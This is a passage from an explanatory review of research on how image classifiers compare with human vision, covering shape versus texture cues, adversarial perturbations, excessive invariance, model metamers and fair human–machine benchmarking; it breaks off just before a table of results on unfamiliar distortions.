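The mixed pictures show which cue a classifier follows when two disagree, and the suppression test measures how well it recognises objects when one cue is weaker. One network can produce both results. Suppose a network gets 3 units of evidence from texture and 2 from shape, and needs at least 1 to recognise an object. In a mixed picture, it chooses the object that matches the texture, because 3 is more than 2. If the texture disappears, it can still recognise the object from the 2 units of shape evidence.

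The dispute is also partly about words, since Geirhos and colleagues call a picture full of bottles texture, while Burgert and colleagues call the outline of each bottle local shape. The experiments consistently show that older convolutional networks depended heavily on small-scale patterns and much less on their arrangement, and that training can change this. In the table, a modern training procedure more than doubles what the same design retains after the fine shuffle. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture.

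### The same pieces in a different order

A network might choose the shape in a mixed picture only because it is bad at using texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one order and another object in a different order, such as a wolf and an elephant. The researchers made the pieces with an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. At each step, they combined the corrections for the two objects. Both pictures in a pair contain the same pieces, so only the arrangement shows which object is present. A network gets credit only if it names both objects, which random guessing among the nine categories would achieve about once in 81 pairs.

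The 86 networks' scores ranged from almost zero to nearly human. Two vision transformers of the same design had similar ImageNet accuracies (76% and 75%), but the one trained on labelled pictures scored 24%, while SigLIP, trained on captioned pictures, scored 78%. The published scores are multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the test used 72 pairs. With a set that small, chance could move a score by several points, but it can't explain a 54-point gap.

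Training on repainted pictures and adversarial training both made networks choose shape more often in the mixed pictures but hardly improved their anagram scores. These methods seem to have made the networks rely less on texture without teaching them much about how parts are arranged.

Doshi and colleagues also examined how DINOv2, which scored 61%, solves the task. Its score collapsed when they let each patch in the middle layers exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they allowed exchanges only with more distant patches. DINOv2 therefore has access to global shape, although Baker and colleagues' conclusion that networks have no such access was reasonable for the networks of 2018.

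Incomplete outlines are still much harder for networks than for people. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people and 1,038 networks objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels, drawn in black and white as separate line segments or dots. The drawings became less fragmented until the person could name the object. People's accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on the fragmentation. Every network did far worse than people, and most did only slightly better than the 8% expected from guessing. Some networks did poorly even on complete outlines, although people and networks all recognised the full-colour pictures perfectly.

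The pieces of an anagram contain unbroken edges and shading, so a network has to relate the pieces but does not have to join separate marks into a line. That may be why networks can do well on anagrams and badly on fragmented drawings. Distribution shift may also explain part of the failure, since the drawings are unlike most training pictures. Seeing several versions of the same object may have helped people. Herzog and colleagues conclude that recognising objects does not require joining contours, since the networks recognise photographs even though they cannot join contours.

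### Patterns that people do not perceive

People can see texture and outline. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks also use predictive patterns that people do not perceive, and that adversarial perturbations work by changing those patterns.

They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two labels, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it is positively correlated with the label:

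average of *y* · *f*(*x*) > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation δ of each picture:

average of [ min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose an outline feature and a faint-pattern feature both equal 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a permitted perturbation can change the outline feature by at most 0.1 but the faint-pattern feature by as much as 3. For a cat, the outline feature stays at or above 0.9, but an attacker can push the faint-pattern feature to −2, which indicates "dog". The two features are equally useful on unperturbed pictures, so ordinary training does not favor the outline.

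To find out whether real pictures contain such fragile features, the researchers built a training set in which hardly anything else predicted the label. For each training picture in CIFAR-10, they computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network, already trained on CIFAR-10, assign the picture to a different class. They then labeled the perturbed picture with that class. For example, a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with the right labels.

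One version of the experiment used wrong labels chosen at random, and another used a fixed rule that, for example, labelled every dog a "cat". Both versions were also repeated on a reduced form of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on ordinary reduced-ImageNet test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
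| Perturbed pictures, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test, because the visible animal predicts the wrong label perfectly. A network that learned to label dogs as cats by their visible appearance would mislabel nearly every ordinary dog and score close to 0%, while guessing would score 10%. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary pictures of cats.

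This may also explain why a perturbation computed for one network misleads another, since both would have learned the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures. The original network's perturbations most often misled the designs that had learned the most from those pictures.

On this account, a network that uses a faint pattern is working as trained. It was trained only to predict labels, and for that task the pattern is as good a cue as an ear or a tail. People see the result as a mistake because they judge the picture by other cues.

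### Objections and replies

The perturbations might contain traces of robust cues as well as fragile ones. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this by training a linear classifier that could use only features proved to be robust. After training on the pictures with random labels, it classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so robust cues explain at least part of that result. After training on the fixed-rule pictures, it scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that they created the fixed-rule version partly to exclude such traces.

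*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) reports a similar result without any perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it correctly classified about 63% of test pictures. Wallace then kept only the 18,768 training pictures that it got wrong, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these errors correctly classified 49.7% of ordinary test pictures. Wallace's explanation is that the errors carry information about the network that made them, so the new network partly copies the old one.

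Engstrom and colleagues answer that the new network copies useful features. A half-trained network might mistake a horse on a green background for a frog, and green does help to identify frogs. This is a good reply, but green is plainly visible, so success after training on wrong labels does not by itself show that a network uses cues people can't see. The evidence for hidden cues comes from combining the wrong labels with perturbations too small to change the visible animal.

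*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some perturbations contain no useful pattern. Nakkiran searched for perturbations that misled one network while ten similar networks kept giving the right label. These perturbations misled the target network 98.6% of the time but misled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary perturbations. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment.

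| Perturbations in the training pictures | Right label on ordinary test pictures | Label predicted by the fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Chosen not to mislead other networks | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With the specially chosen perturbations, the new network learned almost only from the visible animals. With ordinary perturbations, it still followed the visible animals more often than the hidden patterns, so the balance between the two depends on the details of the attack.

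Nakkiran also built a task without any fragile features. Every picture is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule can still classify the pictures correctly after every pixel value changes by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. But a network trained until it also fitted the wrong labels changed its answer on almost all test pictures after changes of 0.01.

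Engstrom and colleagues accept that such faults exist, but they claim that some adversarial perturbations use predictive features, so removing the faults would not be enough to make a network robust. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between networks and that a new network learns nothing from them, as their explanation of transfer would predict.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how often perturbations use features of the data and how often they exploit faults in a single network. They checked how much a perturbation computed for one network changed the outputs of four others that differed only in their random seeds. A change as large as the typical difference between real pictures of the two classes suggests that the perturbation used a feature of the data, while almost no change suggests that it exploited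 a fault in the first network. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the weakest successful perturbations exploited faults, while stronger ones mostly used features.

Random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes also restored the right label to about 86% of the pictures with perturbations chosen not to transfer. After the same changes, pictures with ordinary perturbations kept the wrong label 95% of the time. Crawford and colleagues caution that the two kinds of perturbation probably lie on a continuum. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a different cause, the overlap between features described earlier.

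Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how much the fragile patterns reveal about the objects. They built training sets containing mainly robust or mainly fragile features and trained networks on them in several ways, some without labels. They then measured how accurately a linear classifier could predict the labels from each network's internal representation, as a percentage of the accuracy for a network trained the same way on ordinary pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, networks trained with labels on the fragile features reached 65% of the ordinary accuracy. Networks trained without labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture, reached only 7% when trained on the fragile features, compared with 78% when trained on the robust ones.

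Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are more like shortcuts than real features. Their conclusion is compatible with the original experiment, because a shortcut also predicts the label on ordinary test pictures. But it weakens any suggestion that the fragile features are as informative about objects as the cues people use.

### Changing the order of experience

If the cues depend on training, different training might lead networks to use different cues. Newborns have blurred vision, with little colour and low sensitivity to contrast, and it improves over years. Fine texture is hard for them to see, so early experience might favour larger shapes. That would fit young children's preference for outlines.

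Lu, Thorat and colleagues turned measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into a training schedule (*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, 2025). In one main version, each pass through the training pictures stands for two months of life. The early passes blur the pictures, weaken the colours and remove low-contrast components, and later passes gradually relax these limits. All the tests use sharp pictures.

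The researchers trained ResNet-50 on 1.5 million pictures in 565 categories. After ordinary training, it chose the shape in 34% of its decisions on the mixed pictures and classified 63.0% of ordinary pictures correctly. A version of the schedule tuned for accuracy raised these figures to 70% and 65.0%. With a balanced version, the model chose the shape 83% of the time but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. With a version tuned for shape, it chose the shape 90% of the time, which is within the human range.

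The networks also did better at recognizing abstract shapes hidden in the layout of a scene, so they had not merely stopped using texture. The shape-tuned version trained on ImageNet identified 36% of the hidden shapes, compared with 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 14% for one trained on repainted pictures, and 21% for the vision-language model Gemini 2.0 Flash. Lu and colleagues also report that the networks resisted distortions and adversarial perturbations better.

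Contrast made the largest difference. The network chose the shape 73% of the time with only the contrast schedule, 41% with only blur, 44% with blur and colour, and 85% with all three. The researchers suggest that strong contrasts mostly mark an object's overall structure, while weak ones mostly show texture. When they shuffled the order of the same settings, the network chose the shape less often, so exposure to degraded pictures does not explain the whole effect.

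*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests a related schedule, CATDiet, on networks that learn without labels. Each training video circles a single object. The colour and blur schedules run at the same time, with stages of different lengths.

| Stage | Share of colour kept | Passes through the data | Blur, standard deviation in pixels | Passes through the data |
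|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–36% | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 36–52% | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 52–68% | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 68–84% | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 84–100% | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Training also makes the network's representations of neighbouring frames more similar. These frames show the object from angles about 36 degrees apart. A longer version, CombDiet, uses the schedule for the first 30% of training, then switches to standard pictures while still making the representations of neighbouring frames more similar.

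Cai and colleagues report that every version of CATDiet made object recognition more robust, and that CombDiet beat standard label-free training at recognising objects and judging depth. Their tests included 15 kinds of image damage, silhouettes, mixed pictures and judgements of depth, but not adversarial perturbations. CATDiet lacks a contrast schedule, the part that mattered most for shape preference in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, so its benefits may have little to do with shape preference. Training on blurred pictures could help directly with blurred test pictures, and linking neighbouring frames could help with changes of angle.

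It is also unclear why the effect of early training lasts. Once the pictures become sharp, texture predicts the label again, and a network trained only to reduce its loss should start to use it. Perhaps the network already predicts the labels so well from shape that texture adds little. But the balanced version of the schedule ended up less accurate than ordinary training, so the network could apparently still have improved by using the cues it was not using. The limits on contrast may also last so long that the network trains too little on full pictures. Varying how long training continues after the limits end would help distinguish these explanations.

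## Ignoring too much: different inputs that a classifier treats as the same

A classifier that relies on only some of a picture's cues may not react when the others change. If those changes turn the object into something else, the classifier keeps an answer that is now wrong. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this excessive invariance. An adversarial perturbation changes the classifier's answer while a person's stays the same. Excessive invariance is the reverse, with two pictures *x* and *x*′ such that

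*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) but *o*(*x*′) ≠ *o*(*x*),

where *f* is the classifier and *o*(*x*) is the label a person would give. The classifier that answers "cat" to every picture is the extreme case.

Every classifier has to ignore a great deal. Near any picture, if *r* independent directions of change affect the outputs of a smooth function with *d* inputs, there are generally *d* − *r* independent directions in which a tiny change leaves the outputs the same. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to networks that process linked items, such as papers and their citations. For a network that turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,000 scores, the rule gives at least 149,528 such directions. They do no harm if they correspond only to nuisances such as lighting.

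### The same scores for different pictures

Jacobsen and colleagues tested this with a network that can run backwards. It turns a picture's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, uses the first 1,000 as class scores and ignores the rest when it chooses a label. No information is lost, so running the network backwards turns any such list into a picture. They combined the scores from one ImageNet photograph with the unused numbers from another. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first.

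The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to VGG-19's 28.7%, so it was not an unusually bad classifier. The reversible design was not the cause either, because the researchers could also adjust pictures step by step until their scores in ResNet-152, an ordinary network, nearly matched those of a different picture. However, a camera may never produce such combinations of scores and unused numbers. The experiment shows how little of a picture's visible content the scores depend on, but not how often this causes errors on photographs.

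The researchers blame the usual training loss. Once a few cues predict the label well, the loss is close to zero, and using the other cues would reduce it only slightly. To fix this, they add a second classifier, trained to predict the label from the unused numbers, and train the main network to make those predictions fail. This pushes information about the class into the scores.

### A 3 that becomes a 5

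Adversarial training teaches a network to keep the same answer when an image changes by no more than a fixed pixel distance. Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that this training makes excessive invariance worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* and measured the effect on handwritten digits.

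A 3 that is 20 pixels tall, drawn in pure black and white, can become a 5 if someone erases ten pixels from its upper right and draws ten on its upper left. That changes 20 of the picture's 784 pixels, as many as in a real example that Tramèr and colleagues show. Moving the 3 sideways by one pixel changes at least 40 pixels, because each of its 20 rows changes by at least one pixel at each end of the ink.

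A classifier that keeps its answer under any change to 40 pixels must therefore classify the 5 as a 3. One that keeps its answer under any change to 19 pixels can classify the 5 correctly, but may misclassify the shifted 3. No limit on the number of changed pixels guarantees the right answer on both. The same problem arose earlier with the dimmed picture and the altered speed sign.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the pictures. If a measure always put pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, a program could classify any picture by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

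To test real networks, the researchers took 100 digits and looked for the smallest change that would turn each into a different digit. For each one, they searched the training pictures of other classes, slightly shifted and rotated, for the closest match, then copied over the differences. When they limited the number of changed pixels, they copied only the groups of pixels that seemed necessary. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

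When the number of changed pixels was limited, 55 of the 100 changes succeeded, and these altered 26 pixels on average. When every pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, 37% of the automatic changes and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. The table shows how often three networks agreed with people's new labels.

| Network | Few pixels changed | Every pixel, up to 0.3 | Every pixel, up to 0.4 |
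|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, up to 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, another robust design | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The percentages come from small numbers of digits, but the robust networks did worse in every column. When the researchers trained a series of networks with different limits, those with higher limits agreed less with people. The ordinary network also missed many of the changes, so robust training worsens an existing failure.

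One network was mathematically proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the handmade digits within that limit, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but the correct label in it is the original one, and people no longer saw the original digit.

Such a network can still do well on its test set if the feature it relies on nearly always matches the true class there. Suppose the true class depends only on the sign of feature A, which is 0.5 or −0.5. Feature B is 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as A in a tidy dataset, although not in general. A permitted change of 0.9 can reverse the sign of A but not of B, so robust training teaches the network to rely on B. If a change then moves A from 0.5 to −0.1, the network gives the same answer even though the true class has changed. Tramèr and colleagues suggest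 that the number of bright pixels works like feature B for handwritten 8s.

Training on shifted and rotated digits made the networks agree with people more often, as expected if the problem comes from tidy data. But the networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an ordinary network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that no method had yet improved resistance to changes that people notice but classifiers ignore without losing robustness to ordinary perturbations.

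There is less evidence for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues used digits because no other vision task had networks that withstood large changes. Their argument still applies wherever a permitted change can alter the content. Bartoldson and colleagues later found that even a change of 8/255 can make some small CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable.

### Inputs built to match a network's inner response

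Colour scientists call two lights metamers if they look identical but contain different mixtures of wavelengths. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created the equivalent for artificial networks, called model metamers. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same response as another input at a chosen stage of a network.

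To make one, the researchers recorded the list of numbers *a* that a photograph produced at that stage. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels step by step to reduce

‖*a*′ − *a*‖ / ‖*a*‖,

where *a*′ is the response to the altered noise. Later stages receive only what this stage passes on, so their responses match as well. The researchers kept a metamer only if its match was far closer than that between random pairs of pictures, and if the network gave it the photograph's label. If people share the network's invariances, they should recognise the metamer as the same kind of object.

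Groups of 21 or 22 people sorted metamers from ten vision networks into 16 categories. Metamers from the early stages closely resembled the photographs, and people recognised them. People recognised fewer metamers from later stages, and at the last stages, where many looked like noise, their accuracy was close to the 6.25% expected from guessing. In a hearing test, twenty people listened to metamers from two networks trained to recognise the word in the middle of a two-second clip, and chose among 793 words. Recognition also dropped sharply for metamers from late stages, which sounded like noise.

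Networks trained without labels had the same problem, and so did networks trained on repainted pictures. Networks trained on repainted pictures rely less on texture, so a preference for texture does not explain the problem.

Other networks mostly failed to recognise these late-stage metamers too. Across all stages tested, the metamers that other networks recognised tended to be those people recognised. Much of what each network ignores therefore seems peculiar to that network rather than necessary for the task. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by adjusting one picture to match the responses of four convolutional networks in turn. This produced recognisable late-stage metamers, while using a single network did not. But groups of ordinary vision transformers did not produce recognisable metamers.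 The study also used networks rather than volunteers to judge recognisability.

Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, although those from late stages never became as clear as natural pictures. This is compatible with the results on digits because the two experiments cover different inputs. The altered digits are close enough to the originals to fall within the range where training enforced a constant answer. Metamers can be any distance from the photograph, so training could remove many unrecognisable metamers far from it and still enforce wrong answers close to it.

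More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which could be due to chance. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally robust. The metamers of the version designed to reduce aliasing were much more recognisable, mainly at intermediate stages.

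Metamers prove that a network treats some unrecognisable inputs like a photograph, but they do not show what share of all matching inputs are unrecognisable. The original photograph also matches, and the search returns only the input it reaches from its starting noise. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) found that changing the search's loss can lead to very different conclusions. When Feather and colleagues made the search favour smooth pictures, it helped people recognise an ordinary network's metamers, but less than adversarial training did.

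Nobody can build metamers for a person, because that would require a full record of the brain's responses, so we can't rule out that people have peculiar invariances too. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design greatly reduced the networks' peculiar invariances, so recognition does not seem to require them. This is a reasonable argument that networks could do better, but it doesn't show that people lack such invariances.

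### Stretching a picture without losing the label

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, looked for the largest image changes a network tolerates. They used an image generator that turns 4,096 numbers into a fairly natural picture, and an evolutionary search that repeatedly varies the most successful sets of numbers. The search tried to preserve the response of one output unit, such as the one for "cup", while changing the response at an earlier stage of the network as much as possible. The search needs no gradients, so biologists could in principle use it on nerve cells.

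The kind of change depended on the stage at which the search forced a difference. Forcing the pixels to differ mainly altered brightness and contrast, and forcing a difference at a middle stage altered texture and colour. At a late stage, the search tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the pictures that differed most in their pixels were an average Euclidean distance of 271 from the starting picture, seven times the distance produced by dimming a picture by 20%. The search did not completely preserve the output unit's response, which fell by 34% on average.

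Twenty-five people then sorted pictures made in this way into 12 categories. They recognised more of the pictures from the adversarially trained network than from an ordinary one, but the gap narrowed with layer depth, as recognition fell for the adversarially trained network and rose for the ordinary one. The earlier metamers from ordinary networks had instead become harder to recognise with depth.

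These results are compatible because the methods impose different conditions. A metamer must match the photograph at the chosen stage, whereas the search by Tausani and colleagues makes the picture differ there as much as possible. Their generator also favours natural-looking pictures, so it is unlikely to return the noise that Feather and colleagues found. The trend for robust networks also depends on the type of training. It appeared after training against perturbations of limited Euclidean norm, but other robust networks, trained with the maximum norm instead, recognised the late-stage pictures at least as well as the early ones.

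### How much of image space gets one label

These experiments find individual inputs that a network wrongly accepts. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ask how large the whole set of accepted inputs is, and argue that its size explains adversarial perturbations. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class *c* as

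{ *x* in [0, 1]^*D* : *p*(*c* | *x*) > 0.9 },

which is the set of all pictures that the network assigns to *c* with more than 90% probability. *D* is the number of pixel values, 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample the set, they start from random noise and change the pixels step by step until the probability passes 90%.

They measure the spread of these samples with the participation ratio. A standard calculation finds the independent directions in which the samples vary and the variance λ in each direction. The ratio is

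(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

If two directions have a variance of 1 and the others have none, the ratio is 2² / 2 = 2. If the variances are 9 and 1, it is 10² / 82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

| Samples | Participation ratio, out of 3,072 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 |
| Natural photographs of one class | about 10 |

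Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. Doubling the width of a cube multiplies its volume by 2 for each dimension, or by 2¹⁰ in ten dimensions and 2³⁰⁶⁰ in 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues therefore call the mismatch between networks and people exponential. On ImageNet, the ratio for an ordinary ResNet-50 was above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class.

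A set that extends in more directions tends to lie closer to any given point. A fly in a room is usually closer to a sheet stretched across the room than to a thread. For a flat set that extends far in *d* of the *D* directions, only the other *D* − *d* directions contribute to the distance. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so the expected squared distance from a random picture to the set is about (*D* − *d*)/6. This distance is 510 for *d* = 10, 470 for *d* = 250 and 2 for *d* = 3,060. If the set for "cat" is that close to every picture, a small perturbation can make the classifier label any picture "cat".

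Real sets are finite. When Salvatore and colleagues modeled the set as a finite ellipsoid, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50. That is a distance of about 7, four times the 1.7 produced by changing every CIFAR-10 value by 8/255. The simple model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its full strength.

If the argument is right, networks with higher robust accuracy should have lower participation ratios, and random pictures should lie further from their sets. The researchers tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, and both held. Most samples looked like noise, even for robust networks. The few recognisable ones came from the robust networks' classes with the lowest ratios. The ratios were between 80 and 140 for a horse, a dog and a deer from a network with 71% robust accuracy, and about 300 for a dog and a horse from a network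 with 60%.

### Are the figures comparable?

The figure of 10 for people is too low, because it comes from natural photographs and people also recognise sketches, silhouettes and noisy pictures. Suppose the photographs vary equally in ten directions, and random noise adds the same total variance again, spread evenly over all 3,072. The figure then rises from 10 to about 40. With four times as much noise it reaches about 230, close to the figure for the most robust networks, although people would probably fail on many pictures that noisy. We don't know how far above 10 the true human figure is, but noise of this kind would not bring it near 3,060.

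If a network gives a picture a probability above 90%, it does the same for all pictures close enough to it, in every direction. The set of such pictures therefore has dimension 3,072, in the strict mathematical sense, for every network in the test. The same is presumably true of people, who do not notice tiny changes. The participation ratio measures how evenly a particular sample of pictures spreads across directions, which depends on how the experimenters collected the sample.

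For the networks, the search started from noise, which already has a ratio close to 3,072. An ordinary network becomes confident after a very small change, so the final samples are still mostly the starting noise and keep its ratio. A robust network needs a large change, which replaces much of the noise. The two confirmed predictions may therefore reflect the same fact, that robust networks need larger changes before they become confident. Starting the search from plain grey pictures could give a much lower ratio for the same ordinary network.

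Sample size is a lesser problem. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) shows that the participation ratio is highly biased when samples are few. But *N* pictures can vary in at most *N* − 1 directions, so having too few pictures would limit the networks' figures and could not be the reason they are high.

The 90% threshold also makes the networks harder to compare. When robust networks classify a CIFAR-10 photograph correctly, they typically assign only 60 to 70% probability to its class, so their sets leave out many ordinary photographs. Ordinary networks often assign 95% or more, so part of the drop from 3,060 to 250 may come from the threshold being stricter for robust networks. The researchers' test of CLIP has a similar weakness, because it required a similarity of 0.6 between picture and caption, while real photographs typically reach about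 0.3 with a simple caption such as "an image of a cat".

Even with comparable figures, a correlation across 18 networks would not show that large sets cause adversarial vulnerability. The robust networks are robust mainly because of adversarial training, which could shrink the sets as a side effect. A direct test would be to train networks to have smaller sets without using adversarial perturbations, then measure whether their robust accuracy rises.

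## Whether machines now see as robustly as people

The tests described so far give mixed results. In the experiment on unusual poses, Gemini 1.5 Flash came within about a point of people who had unlimited time, but other models fell far behind. On AppCon-Bench, a recent Qwen model did slightly better than people when the light changed but worse when the shape changed. Such results depend both on how well people and models see and on how the experimenters set up the comparison.

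### What a fair comparison needs

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies a distinction from linguistics and the study of infants. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed babies objects that seemed to float without support, the babies stared longer, as if surprised. Removing a practical limit can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one sign language, but it learned only some words and short phrases, not the grammar.

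Firestone recommends giving machines the limits that people have, as Elsayed and colleagues did when they blurred pictures for their networks as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Firestone also recommends giving people the limits that machines have, which can be done by showing them a picture for a fraction of a second. The third recommendation is to adapt the task so that it demands the same of both. This includes giving both the same answer options, because choosing among 1,000 labels is harder than choosing among 16.

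Whether most models beat people can depend on the viewing conditions alone. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people and 20 models 960 questions about pictures, taken from ten existing tests and reduced to two possible answers each. People who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds, and the question only afterwards, were right 67% of the time, and 13 of the 20 models beat them. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked were right 81% of the time, and only six models beat them, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

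Kang and colleagues also checked 101 reports that introduced tests of this kind. About half gave no human score, and only one stated a time limit for its human participants. *V\**, a test of small details in large photographs, had a published human score of 99%, but people in the new study reached at most 61% on a sample of its questions. They could not zoom in, so the right human score for comparison depends on whether a fair test should allow zooming. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability.

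The way a test's questions are selected can create a gap between people and a model that are equally accurate. Suppose each answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. A test-maker keeps the 900 questions that people got right. The model is right on 810 of these and wrong on 90. The test-maker then discards two thirds of the 810 as too easy for models, which leaves 270 right answers and 90 wrong ones. People now score 100% and the model 75%.

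### Whether two observers make the same mistakes

Equal accuracy does not imply that two observers recognise pictures in the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore proposed error consistency, the measure that Huber and colleagues later used with children. If two observers are right on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the pictures and their errors are unrelated, the share on which both are right or both are wrong is

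*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

If they actually agree on a share *c*_obs, their error consistency is

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

A value of 1 means they err on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance.

Suppose a person is right on 80 of 100 pictures and a network on 60. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. If both are right on 55 pictures and both wrong on 15, they agree on 70, so κ = (0.70 − 0.56) / 0.44 ≈ 0.32.

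In this example κ can't reach 1. It is highest, at 0.55, when the network fails on all 20 pictures that the person gets wrong, plus 20 others, so that they agree on 80 pictures. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that κ is always low when two accuracies differ widely, so a low value may reflect only that one observer is better.

Two observers can have a high κ and still use different methods, just as two sorting programs can return the same list by different steps. People also sometimes make random mistakes, so even two people who see in the same way will have a κ below 1. The κ between a machine and a person is therefore more usefully compared with the κ between two people than with 1.

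Geirhos and colleagues made that comparison for 16 networks trained on ImageNet. On line drawings and on the pictures that mix one object's outline with another's surface, κ between networks and people was close to zero. People agreed with one another well beyond chance, and the networks agreed with one another even more, despite their different designs.

### Unfamiliar distortions

In the 2018 experiments by Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, people beat ordinary networks on nearly every distortion. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos and colleagues, 2021) reported a much smaller difference. According to *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025), many of the best models in that study matched or beat people on most of the distorted picture sets.

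One possible reason was that the distortions were no longer new to the models. The standard test, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet photographs. A network trained only on clean photographs has to generalise to these, but one trained on billions of web pictures has probably seen many blurred and badly compressed ones. Li, Klein and colleagues (*LAION-C*, 2025) searched LAION, a large public collection of captioned web pictures, and easily found the kinds of damage used in ImageNet-C.

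They therefore designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web. By a standard measure that compares two sets of pictures using a network's features, the new pictures were further from LAION than those in ImageNet-C (about 70 against 40). Models also classified them less accurately, but this is weaker evidence that the distortions were unfamiliar, since familiar distortions can also be hard.

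Nineteen students each classified 600 pictures in a dark room, 11,400 in all. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the students then had two seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers also tested 58 vision networks, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same 16 categories. The table gives accuracy averaged over five strengths of each distortion. Guessing would score 6.25%.

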